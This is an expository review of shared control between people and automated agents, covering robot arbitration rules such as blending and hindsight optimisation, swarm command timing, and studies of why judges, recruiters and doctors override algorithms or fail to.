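The person pushes a joystick in some direction. The agent infers what the person is trying to reach from that push and earlier ones, then computes its own command for getting there. An arbitration rule combines the two commands into one, which the robot carries out. The person sees where the robot has gone and pushes again.

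The most common arbitration rule is linear blending, a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_agent

Here u is the command the robot receives and α is the agent's share of control, from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the agent alone). Designers may fix α or let it rise as the agent becomes more certain of the goal. Averaging works well when the best command lies between the person's command and the agent's, because their errors partly cancel. But averaging may also make the robot do something that neither of them chose.

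### When two safe commands average to a collision

Suppose a robot is approaching a post. The person's commands would take it one metre to the left of the post's centre, and the agent's would take it one metre to the right. If the robot follows a weighted average of the two, with weight α on the agent's commands, it passes 2α − 1 metres to the right of the centre. When α is 0.5, the two cancel and the robot drives straight into the post. If it needs 0.7 metres of clearance, every α between 0.15 and 0.85 causes a collision.

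Moving α outside that range avoids the post but leaves either the person or the agent with most of the control. At 0.1 the agent hardly helps, and at 0.9 it overrules a person whose route was safe. Trautman (2015) proves in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* when this dilemma arises. If the person and the agent each have a single best route, with other routes getting steadily worse on either side of it, some weighted average is the best compromise between safety, efficiency and the person's wishes. This is generally not true if either has two or more separate good routes.

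Trautman proposes instead that the agent consider all its safe routes and choose among them based on the person's command. In the example, the agent's options would also include a slightly longer route to the left of the post, and it would take that route because the person is steering left. Trautman did not test this experimentally, but a simulation in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) confirmed the problem with blending. Even a nearly perfect simulated person had collisions when the robot's assistance aimed for the other side of an obstacle.

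Averaging the person's commands with the agent's can lead to worse performance than either would achieve alone, even when both are competent. A more skilled person wouldn't remove the loss, because the averaging causes it.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Another weakness of blending is that the agent usually waits until it is fairly sure of the person's goal before it helps. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a blending method on people using a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. For 69 percent of the time, the agent was too unsure of the goal to help, and it took 29 seconds on average to first become confident enough.

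Their own method, hindsight optimisation, helps with several possible goals at once. The agent gives each bite a probability and updates it with every push of the joystick. For each bite, it estimates the cost of finishing the task after each movement it could make now. It then chooses the movement a with the lowest average cost:

average cost of a = Σ P(goal) × (cost of a if that is the goal)

Suppose the agent estimates a 40 percent chance that the person wants the left bite, 35 percent the middle and 25 percent the right. Turning the fork downwards saves ten seconds whichever bite the person wants. Moving left saves two seconds if they want the left bite and wastes two if they don't, for an average loss of 0.4 seconds. The agent therefore turns the fork and lets the person choose the direction.

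The calculation assumes the agent will learn the true goal immediately after this movement, which is where "hindsight" comes from. This assumption makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second, but it also means the agent never moves just to find out what the person wants.

In the feeding experiment, 23 able-bodied people made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Among the 22 people in the analysis, 19 missed a bite at least once under direct control, compared with eight when the robot worked alone. Hindsight optimisation had the highest average success rate. Its lead over direct control and blending was statistically significant, but its small lead over full autonomy could have been due to chance. Full autonomy was the fastest method.

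If that small lead is real, it probably came from people correcting slight errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. They had to work against the agent, which kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. The comparison also favors full autonomy, because the robot chose which bite to spear when it worked alone, but with the other methods it had to reach the bite the person had named.

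### Staying close to the person's command

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed an agent that learns by trial and error to estimate the value of every available action from the situation and the person's command. The agent discards any action whose value is too far below the best, then carries out the remaining action closest to the command. Unlike hindsight optimisation, this method doesn't need a list of possible goals or a model of how people pursue them.

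A tolerance setting determines how much worse than the agent's preferred action a person's command can be before the agent in effect overrides it. If action values run from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 0.6, the agent allows any action worth at least 4. With a tolerance of 0 it always takes the action it considers best, and with a tolerance of 1 it always obeys.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a video game in which the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent can't see the flags, so it must work out the landing site from the pilot's commands. The table shows results for two simulated pilots, one that was slow to change its actions and one that often pressed the wrong key.

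| Who flies | Landed at the site | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Slow pilot alone | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Slow pilot with agent | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Error-prone pilot alone | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| Error-prone pilot with agent | 24.0% | 16.0% |

Adding the slow pilot to the agent produced 26 more successful landings and three more crashes per 100 flights. The team is therefore better than the agent alone unless a crash is at least about nine times as bad as a successful landing is good.

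Twelve people then played an easier version of the game, making 30 attempts alone and 30 with the agent. All twelve landed at the site more often and crashed less often with the agent's help. They also landed at the site more often than the agent did alone, but crashed more often than it did. The pattern was the same for four people who flew a real drone to a landing pad while pointing its camera at an object that only they knew about.

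In these experiments, the agent is much better than the person at avoiding crashes but nearly useless at reaching the right place, so which of them is "less capable" depends on what we measure. An analyst who looked only at crashes would conclude that the people made a good agent worse.

The benefit also depends on training the agent for its particular partner, as in the chess experiments with Maia. One simulated pilot used only the side thrusters, to signal which way to go. The pair landed 46 percent of their flights when the agent had trained with that pilot, and 10 percent or less when it had trained with other pilots or with none.

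Later work produced larger gains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms in conditions that made depth hard to judge. They succeeded 51.4 percent of the time alone and 98.2 percent of the time with a learned assistant that was not given their intended platform.

### Sharing control with general-purpose robot models

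In recent research, people share control of robots with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) added joystick control to one of these models, π0.5, without retraining it. They compared three arbitration rules, all of which give the agent full control whenever the person isn't touching the joystick.

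The takeover rule gives the person full control as soon as they push the stick. Fixed blending sets α to 0.5 while they are pushing. The agreement rule calculates α from the angle between the two commands:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle

If the two commands point the same way, c is 1 and the agent has more than 99 percent of the control. If they point in opposite directions, the person has more than 99 percent. If they are at right angles, each has half. So if a person steers diagonally left around a post while the agent steers diagonally right, the arm would go straight ahead and hit it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the person can pull the arm back the way it came.

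Fourteen people used each rule on two simulated tasks, including putting cups onto plates. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching the arm through a webcam.

| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Both, fixed blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
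| Both, agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Both, takeover rule | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With the real arm, all three rules did much better than either party alone, and people used the joystick less than half the time. In simulation, people did no better with fixed blending than they did alone. This is probably because one task required the person to push directly against the agent for a long time, and averaging two equal and opposite commands produces no movement.

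The person was the more capable party in those tasks, but the agent was more capable in another benchmark, CALVIN, where the arm had to complete chains of five tasks with 12 seconds for each. The agent alone completed 19 of 30 chains. Expert users alone completed none within the time limit and 14 when they had three times as long. Under the agreement rule, the users and the agent together completed 23, with the users using the joystick in only 14 percent of steps.

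The difference between 19 and 23 chains could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that a less capable person improved a more capable agent. Such an improvement is plausible, though, because the experts' main weakness was speed, and a person too slow to do a task in 12 seconds may still see at once that the arm is reaching for the wrong object.

Other new methods pass the person's command into the agent's planning instead of averaging the two outputs. In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) compare the first approach to wiring in series and the second to wiring in parallel. Flow Reversal Steering (2026), one of the new methods, described by Zhou and colleagues, converts a person's rough command into a similar movement that the agent's model might have produced itself. This resembles Trautman's idea of choosing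 among the agent's safe routes. Another new method, Assistron (2026), identifies the phases of a task in which the agent needs a person's help.

Fixed blending may be riskier when there is no time to correct it. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) had 32 drivers in a simulator share control equally with the car after a takeover request. On average, drivers kept a safer time gap from the car ahead. But several crashed while sharing control when the car ahead braked hard at the moment of the request.

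### Switching control outright

A rule that gives one party full control at a time can't average two good commands into a bad one, but it has to account for the loss from each handover. Banik and Hovakimyan's August 2026 rule weighs the expected benefit of a takeover against that loss. It also gives a threshold for when a person should take over without waiting for the agent to ask.

In the model, each moment of a flight adds a running cost that depends on how far the drone is from its target and on who is flying. An attempted takeover by the person adds a cost, h, for the mental effort and the risk of the transition. A handover request from the agent adds a cost, a. A takeover always succeeds if the agent has requested it. Otherwise it succeeds with probability p, which represents how ready the person is to intervene. A tired or very trusting person has a low p.

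Let D be the future cost saved by a successful takeover. There are three options:

| Option | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps control | 0 |
| The person takes over unasked | p·D − h |
| The agent asks and the person takes over | D − h − a |

Taking over unasked is better than leaving the agent in control if D is more than h ÷ p. It is better than an agreed handover if D is less than a ÷ (1 − p). Both can be true only if:

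p ≥ h ÷ (h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the person should take over unasked when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and should wait for an agreed handover when D is larger. If p is 0.4, taking over unasked is never the best option.

The threshold depends only on the relative size of the two switching costs. An alarm that made it easier for the person to step in would lower h and therefore the threshold. In the more general version, the two switching costs can depend differently on factors such as height and speed, so the threshold also varies with the drone's situation.

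The person's flying skill affects D, not the threshold. If the agent would do the rest of the task better, D is negative and no value of p makes a takeover worthwhile. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that someone whose p stays above the threshold may be intervening too much, but the formula can't show this because it doesn't include whether the interventions help.

### Commands that come too early or too late

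A correct intervention can still do harm if it comes at the wrong time. The clearest examples come from robot swarms, in which each robot follows simple rules based on what its neighbours are doing. A swarm needs time to settle after a command. Suppose an operator tells 30 drones to turn north, then orders them east while half are still turning. The drones may copy neighbours that are facing different ways, and the swarm may split. If the operator had waited ten seconds, the same order might have turned all the drones together.

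*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where leaving a swarm alone for a while improves the result. The study found evidence of this effect when people directed a simulated swarm to search for targets. Operators dealt with it in two ways that were equally successful, so there may be no single right amount of waiting.

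*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. The algorithm must calculate how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible moment. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests that the moment may be estimated with less computation from the time since the last command, how well the robots' directions match and how closely they stay together.

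In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), operators learned to approximate the best time to give the robots input, and they performed better when displays showed how closely the robots agreed with each other.

To measure how much a badly timed command hurts performance, we have to compare it with the same command sent later, as well as with no command. Waiting also hurts performance if the swarm is flying towards a cliff in the meantime.

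Commands can also arrive too late. In *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy*, Trautman (2015) considers an operator whose video is one second old and whose commands take another second to reach the robot. Obeying such a command literally could make the robot unstable, so Trautman proposes treating it as evidence of what the operator wanted two seconds ago. Older commands get less weight, but a robot that discounts commands too heavily will stop following them.

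### One operator and several vehicles

When one person supervises several vehicles and an agent schedules them as a group, rejecting a single recommendation can affect all of them. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), people supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles while a scheduler proposed new plans at different rates. Operators who often rejected the scheduler's plans performed worse.

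This is consistent with the operators replacing better plans with worse ones, but it doesn't prove it. The experiment varied how often new plans appeared, but the operators decided how many to reject. People who had already fallen behind may have rejected plans because they had no time to study them. Rejecting plans may also have taken attention away from the vehicles, in which case even well-judged rejections would have hurt performance.

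There is little evidence from real fleets. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots who supervise delivery drones, notes that many organisations treat the number of drones per pilot as the key measure. It finds no conclusive data on the range of factors that reduce performance in such highly automated systems.

### Why some users prefer more control

People who use assistive robots don't always want the method that performs best. In the feeding experiment, participants tended to rank direct control above full autonomy, although direct control was slower, took more effort and missed more often. The difference in ranking was not statistically significant.

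Some of their reasons concerned the result. One participant said that full autonomy was the fastest and easiest method but "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". For that person, a robot that quickly delivers the wrong food has failed, even if the delivery counts as a success in the experiment. Another participant said that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate", and a robot that chose food better would not fix that.

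People also judged the robot's mistakes more harshly than their own. Of the eight participants whose robot missed under full autonomy, five criticised the algorithm. Of the 19 who missed under direct control, only two mentioned their own performance, and others blamed the joystick or the viewing angle.

Better performance didn't guarantee approval in an easier task either. Javdani and colleagues had ten people with robotics experience pick up objects using blending and hindsight optimisation. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and knew it, but they leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending and 4 meant no preference. With so few people, that preference could be due to chance. One participant found hindsight optimisation faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

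Everyone in the feeding experiment was able-bodied, and somebody who depends on a robot arm every day may feel differently. Zhou, Yang and colleagues also tested their system at home with a 40-year-old man, paralysed by a spinal cord injury 20 years earlier, who worked large joysticks with his shoulders. With the real arm, sharing control cut his average time by 15.5 percent and left his success rate unchanged, but he found it more work than direct control. In simulation, two of the three sharing rules were less work for him than direct control. He still ranked direct control first both with the real arm and in simulation, whereas none of the 13 able-bodied people who used the real arm ranked it first.

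He was unusually skilled at controlling robots and had no training with the shared system, so practice might change his mind. But other users have shown the same preference. Zhou, Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some chose to keep more control even though it reduced their performance. Javdani and colleagues cite an earlier study of an assistive arm in which users preferred more control when it made no clear difference to their speed.

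Success rates and completion times can't show whether such a preference is a mistake, because they don't measure how tiring the method is, whether the person can predict what the arm will do, or how much the person values feeding themselves. Someone who chooses direct control to eat their own dinner is also the person most affected by the slower bites and dropped food, whereas the consequences of a judge overriding a risk score fall mostly on other people.

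## Why people override the wrong cases

Someone who insists on steering a robot arm may value control, but the judges, recruiters and doctors in the earlier studies were mostly trying to get the right answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why these professionals so often overrode the agent when it was right, and each explanation implies a different remedy. More feedback, for example, won't help much if judges override an algorithm to avoid blame.

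### Mixing two forecasts by a fixed weight

People often settle on a forecast somewhere between an agent's and their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting. People who do this give the agent's forecast the same weight in every case, whether or not they know something the agent doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products, and a shop manager would have guessed 80 for each. The manager also knows that a school is about to order 60 of the first product, which the algorithm doesn't know. The best forecast for that product is 160, the algorithm's 100 plus the school's 60. The manager's own forecast is 140 (80 plus 60), and averaging it with the algorithm's 100 gives 120, which is 40 too low. The manager knows nothing extra about the second product and should leave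 its forecast at 100, but averaging the two forecasts gives 90.

The manager has followed the algorithm too closely on the first product and not closely enough on the second. A different fixed weight wouldn't solve the problem, because the manager should go beyond their own forecast on the first product and ignore it on the second.

Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people online an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Fixed weighting increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25 percent. This supports the explanation, because people can't tell which of their information is private unless they know what the algorithm already has. In a third experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information reduced error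 by 34 percent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related mistake called correlation neglect, or treating overlapping information as if it were independent. The radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight also made this mistake, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). If a radiologist and a more accurate AI disagree about a shadow both have seen, the radiologist's opinion adds little, but it adds much more if it draws on the patient's history, which the AI hasn't seen.

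Averaging can reduce error, though. If the algorithm is typically off by 10 units and the person by 20, and their errors are independent, giving the person a fifth of the weight reduces the typical error to about 9. Giving the person half the weight raises it to about 11.

People also give some agents more weight than others. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications, most of them with an AI's recommendations. Recruiters who knew their AI was right about 85 percent of the time followed it in 74 percent of cases, while those whose AI was right 75 percent of the time followed it in 53 percent. They adjusted to the AI's overall quality, though they may have been poor at adjusting from one application to the next.

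### Never finding out who was right

A doctor who rejects an algorithm's recommendation to do a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had cancer. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person in this position, who doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are but starts with some belief about it.

The doctor and the machine assess each patient separately. The doctor then combines the two assessments, giving the machine's more weight the more they trust it, and orders a biopsy if cancer seems likely enough. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only after a biopsy, so their trust in it changes only then.

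For example, say the doctor correctly classifies 80 percent of patients with cancer and 80 percent of those without. The machine correctly classifies 90 percent of each, but as far as the doctor knows, it might classify only 70 percent correctly. If 20 of every 100 patients have cancer, a doctor who trusts the machine will order 26 biopsies per 100 patients, 18 for patients with cancer and 8 for patients without.

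Each cancer found multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. After 18 cancers and 8 false alarms, the odds have fallen about 70-fold, even though the machine is the better kind.

The doctor now goes back to their own judgment and orders biopsies for the patients they suspect. Some of these biopsies show that the machine was right to say there was no cancer, so the doctor's trust in it recovers. The doctor starts following it again, more false alarms accumulate, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, the doctor never stops wavering. In this example, that happens whenever fewer than about a third of patients have cancer. When the condition is common and the machine is worse than the doctor, the doctor may become permanently convinced that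 the machine is better.

The doctor misjudges the machine by ignoring the 74 patients who had no biopsy. A worse machine would have raised 38 alarms instead of 26, so the small number of alarms is evidence that this machine is good. Counting this evidence would turn the 70-fold fall in the odds that the machine is good into a several-thousand-fold rise. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who took these unverified cases into account, or who saw every outcome, would eventually learn the truth about the machine.

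This is a model, and no real doctors took part. Feedback also doesn't seem to be enough to stop needless overrides. Dell'Acqua had recruiters work through eight practice applications with the AI and told them after each one whether their decision was correct. One group's AI was never wrong, and the recruiters in that group knew it had been right more than 99 percent of the time. They still overrode about 15 percent of its recommendations in the applications that followed.

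Missing feedback also affects some overrides more than others. Judges often hear what released defendants went on to do, but never what jailed defendants would have done if released. If missing feedback is the main cause of mistaken overrides, judges should take longer to stop making mistaken detentions than mistaken releases.

### Seeing the agent make a mistake

People may also give too much weight to the errors they do see. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a person who gives a machine's errors enough extra weight can become permanently convinced that the machine is worse than they are, even when it is better.

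*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found evidence in five studies that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both, or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their own bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

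Almost everyone who uses an algorithm regularly will see it fail. An algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases. If a user who is right 80 percent of the time then abandons it, they will make an average of 10 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In six experiments, ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

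The main difference is probably that these participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. They were also usually comparing it with another adviser instead of with themselves. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than ordinary people did. Someone who can override an agent at work has usually seen it fail, is comparing it with their own judgment and has some expertise, so the result from Dietvorst and colleagues is more likely to apply to them.

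But their participants made a single choice about all future forecasts, so the result better explains why someone might give up on an agent altogether than why they override it in the wrong cases. People also override agents without having seen them make an error, as the recruiters with the perfect AI did. The recruiters whose AI was right 85 percent of the time would have seen about one mistake in their eight practice applications, and they still followed the AI in most cases.

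### Less effort and fading skill

The better an agent is, the less a person gains by checking its work. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, checking raises that chance by 25 points, so the person checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, checking raises it by only 15 points, so the person accepts every recommendation and is wrong in 15 percent of cases, which is worse than with the less accurate AI.

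To test this, Dell'Acqua used applications from people whose mathematical ability was known from a standard test. The recruiters had to pick the candidates whose ability was above a certain level, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows results for the 32 applications after practice, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| Recruiter's AI | AI's accuracy alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
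|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 s |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 s |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 s |

Recruiters with the better AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The groups clicked to see more of an application about the same number of times.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The weaker AI's advantage came close to statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only when Dell'Acqua scored decisions on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence.

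Recruiters with the better AI did about 11 percentage points worse than the AI alone. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had paid no attention and accepted every recommendation. Low effort may explain why they couldn't tell which recommendations to reject, but not why they rejected a quarter of them. Dell'Acqua's model can't explain those rejections either, because it assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right, and these recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time without an AI.

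The figures for the weaker AI together imply that recruiters caught about 95 percent of its errors. That is hard to believe, so the reported share of recommendations that recruiters followed may be inaccurate. The 11-point loss with the better AI doesn't depend on that share.

Recruiters who reported a lot of hiring experience were no better than the others at avoiding needless overrides. With the perfect AI, they were right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the others.

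Over months or years, people who rarely do a task themselves may also lose the skill to judge it. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews recent evidence that prolonged AI use weakens critical thinking, vigilance and the ability to recognise abnormalities. For example, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who have to approve one action after another also stop reading them closely.

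Some of this evidence concerns attention more than skill. A programmer who misses a bug while skimming an agent's code may still be able to find it when asked to look. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. They argue for better support for human supervisors, so they had little reason to dwell on studies that found no decline.

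Dell'Acqua's experiment was too short to test for lost skill. Recruiters were about as accurate on the last 16 applications as on the 16 before. However, recruiters with the weaker AI went from spending 12 seconds more on each application than recruiters with no AI to spending 8 seconds more.

It is also unclear how lost skill would affect the number of overrides. Supervisors who don't notice their decline may override as often as before and be right less often. Those who do notice may stop overriding, even when the agent is clearly wrong.

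### Who gets the blame

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the decision-maker new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky's bail system that makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. In spring 2011, judges could already hear whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The formula stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

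If recommendations matter only because they convey information, this one should have had little effect. Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who didn't. Release without money bail became about 50 percent more common in the first group.

Part of that increase may have come from new information, because judges seem to have ignored the risk level in about a fifth of cases before the law required them to consider it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Release without money bail also became 15 percentage points more common for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

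Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistake is visible only if a released defendant misses court or commits a crime. Suppose a judge considers the blame for such a mistake ten times as bad as jailing a defendant. The judge will then release only defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 10 percent. If the legislature's recommendation takes half of the blame, the limit rises to 20 percent, and the judge will release a defendant with a 15 percent risk without any new information about that risk.

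The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Judges may instead have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason.

Fear of blame can cause too many overrides in one institution and too few in another. When an algorithm recommends release, fear of blame encourages judges to override it and jail people needlessly. The safety operator of an automated car has a similar incentive to override, because people notice a crash but usually don't notice a needless takeover.

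The same fear discourages overrides in a clinic where software flags patients as high risk. If a therapist sends a flagged patient home and something goes wrong, there is a written record that the therapist was warned. Albright quotes a school therapist who worries about this, and describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained that the bail decision had departed from the risk assessment.

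Blame can't explain every override, however. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study often released defendants the formula recommended detaining, even though those releases exposed the judges to the most blame.

Liability may also shape the advice itself. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a company that shares the losses from mistakes with the person who takes its algorithm's advice. The company does best by designing the advice to influence which cases the person reviews, and this can mean giving the same advice in cases that call for different decisions. The person may then override the wrong cases because the advice doesn't distinguish them from the right ones.

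### Telling the causes apart in real records

Each cause should leave a different pattern in records of overrides.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighting | People move a similar share of the way from the agent's forecast to their own, with or without private information |
| Missing feedback | Mistaken overrides persist mainly where the override hides the outcome, and become rarer once people see those outcomes |
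| Reaction to errors | People override more after seeing the agent make a mistake, even in unrelated kinds of case |
| Less effort | People spend less time on each case and catch a smaller share of comparable errors as the agent improves |
| Lost skill | People get worse at cases they handle without the agent |
| Blame | People override towards the option whose mistakes stay hidden, and change their behaviour when liability changes but information doesn't |

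Some patterns could have more than one cause. For example, bail judges became stricter after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime, perhaps because they overestimated the risk or feared the publicity. Comparing how judges responded to widely reported arrests and to ones that only the court knew about would help separate these explanations.

Lost skill and low effort can also look alike, because in both cases people miss more of the agent's errors. To tell them apart, an employer could withhold the agent's advice in a random sample of cases and pay a bonus for accuracy in some of them. If the bonus restores people's earlier performance, they had probably been making less effort, and if it doesn't, they have probably lost skill.

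To identify fixed weighting, an analyst needs to know what the person thought before seeing the agent's recommendation and what private information they had. Ordinary records often leave this out. Kentucky's court data, for example, don't include what officials told the judge about each defendant, so an analyst can't tell whether a judge who rejected a recommendation had information that the formula didn't use.

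## When a weaker person's override still helps

A person who predicts worse than an agent on average can still improve on its predictions if they know something it doesn't. Their overrides can also help when the agent is malfunctioning or its designers gave it the wrong objective.

### The professor with a broken leg

In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, Meehl imagined a sociologist whose formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The sociologist should drop the forecast, even if the formula generally predicts cinema visits better than any sociologist or doctor.

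A fact that the formula leaves out justifies an override only if it is strong enough to reverse the forecast. If the formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, and a broken leg keeps 49 out of 50 cinema-goers at home, then breaking a leg lowers the professor's chance to about 2 percent. A cold that keeps one in five at home lowers it only to 72 percent, so the best forecast is still that the professor will go. Someone who overrides the formula because of the cold will usually be wrong, even though the cold is relevant.

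An override also helps only if the formula doesn't already include the fact that prompted it. If the formula already took the professor's health into account, an override would count the injury twice, as federal probation officers may have done with drug abuse.

Facts like this should also be rare. Somebody can measure the effect of a common fact and add it to the formula, but the records behind the formula may not include a single broken leg. A good agent also makes few errors for a person to correct. If it is wrong in 10 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, a person who finds a "broken leg" in 30 of them must be wrong at least 20 times, even if they catch every error. If all errors are equally serious, nobody can improve on that agent while overriding it more than 20 percent of the time.

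A private fact that comes up fairly often can justify overrides until someone gives the agent that information. Car-parts buyers, for example, heard from manufacturers which new parts were failing. But most private facts are probably more like the cold than the broken leg. The better bail judges seem to have told the two kinds apart, while the weaker ones gave too much weight to details such as a missing telephone number.

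### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

An agent that usually outperforms a person may do much worse than that person while it has a fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used county records to predict whether each child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. It showed the worker the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

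The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

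| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, other cases | about 30% |

Workers rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels, compared with 34 percent of all labels. Most of the labels they rejected were probably not mistaken. For even half of them to be mistaken, about 40 percent of all labels would have to be, which is unlikely because most scores were right or nearly right. Rejecting a label that wasn't mistaken wasn't necessarily an error, since a worker might have known that a recent investigation had found nothing.

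The workers did much better when a score was too low. When a family should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about equally often whatever score the tool showed, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations also tended to find real problems. Among families shown a score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

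The hotline workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could still hear the caller and read the county's records, so a worker who judged a report mainly from those would have investigated a dangerous case whatever score the screen showed. If that is what happened, people protect against a fault only while they have their own source of information and know how to use it. These workers had all the original data and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff might depend on it more.

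Because the study looked back at an accident, it can't show which of the workers' advantages mattered. It also measured their decisions mainly against the corrected score, which is only a forecast, and nobody knows what happened to children in the cases that workers should have investigated but didn't. We therefore can't tell whether the workers did better overall than the faulty tool would have done alone.

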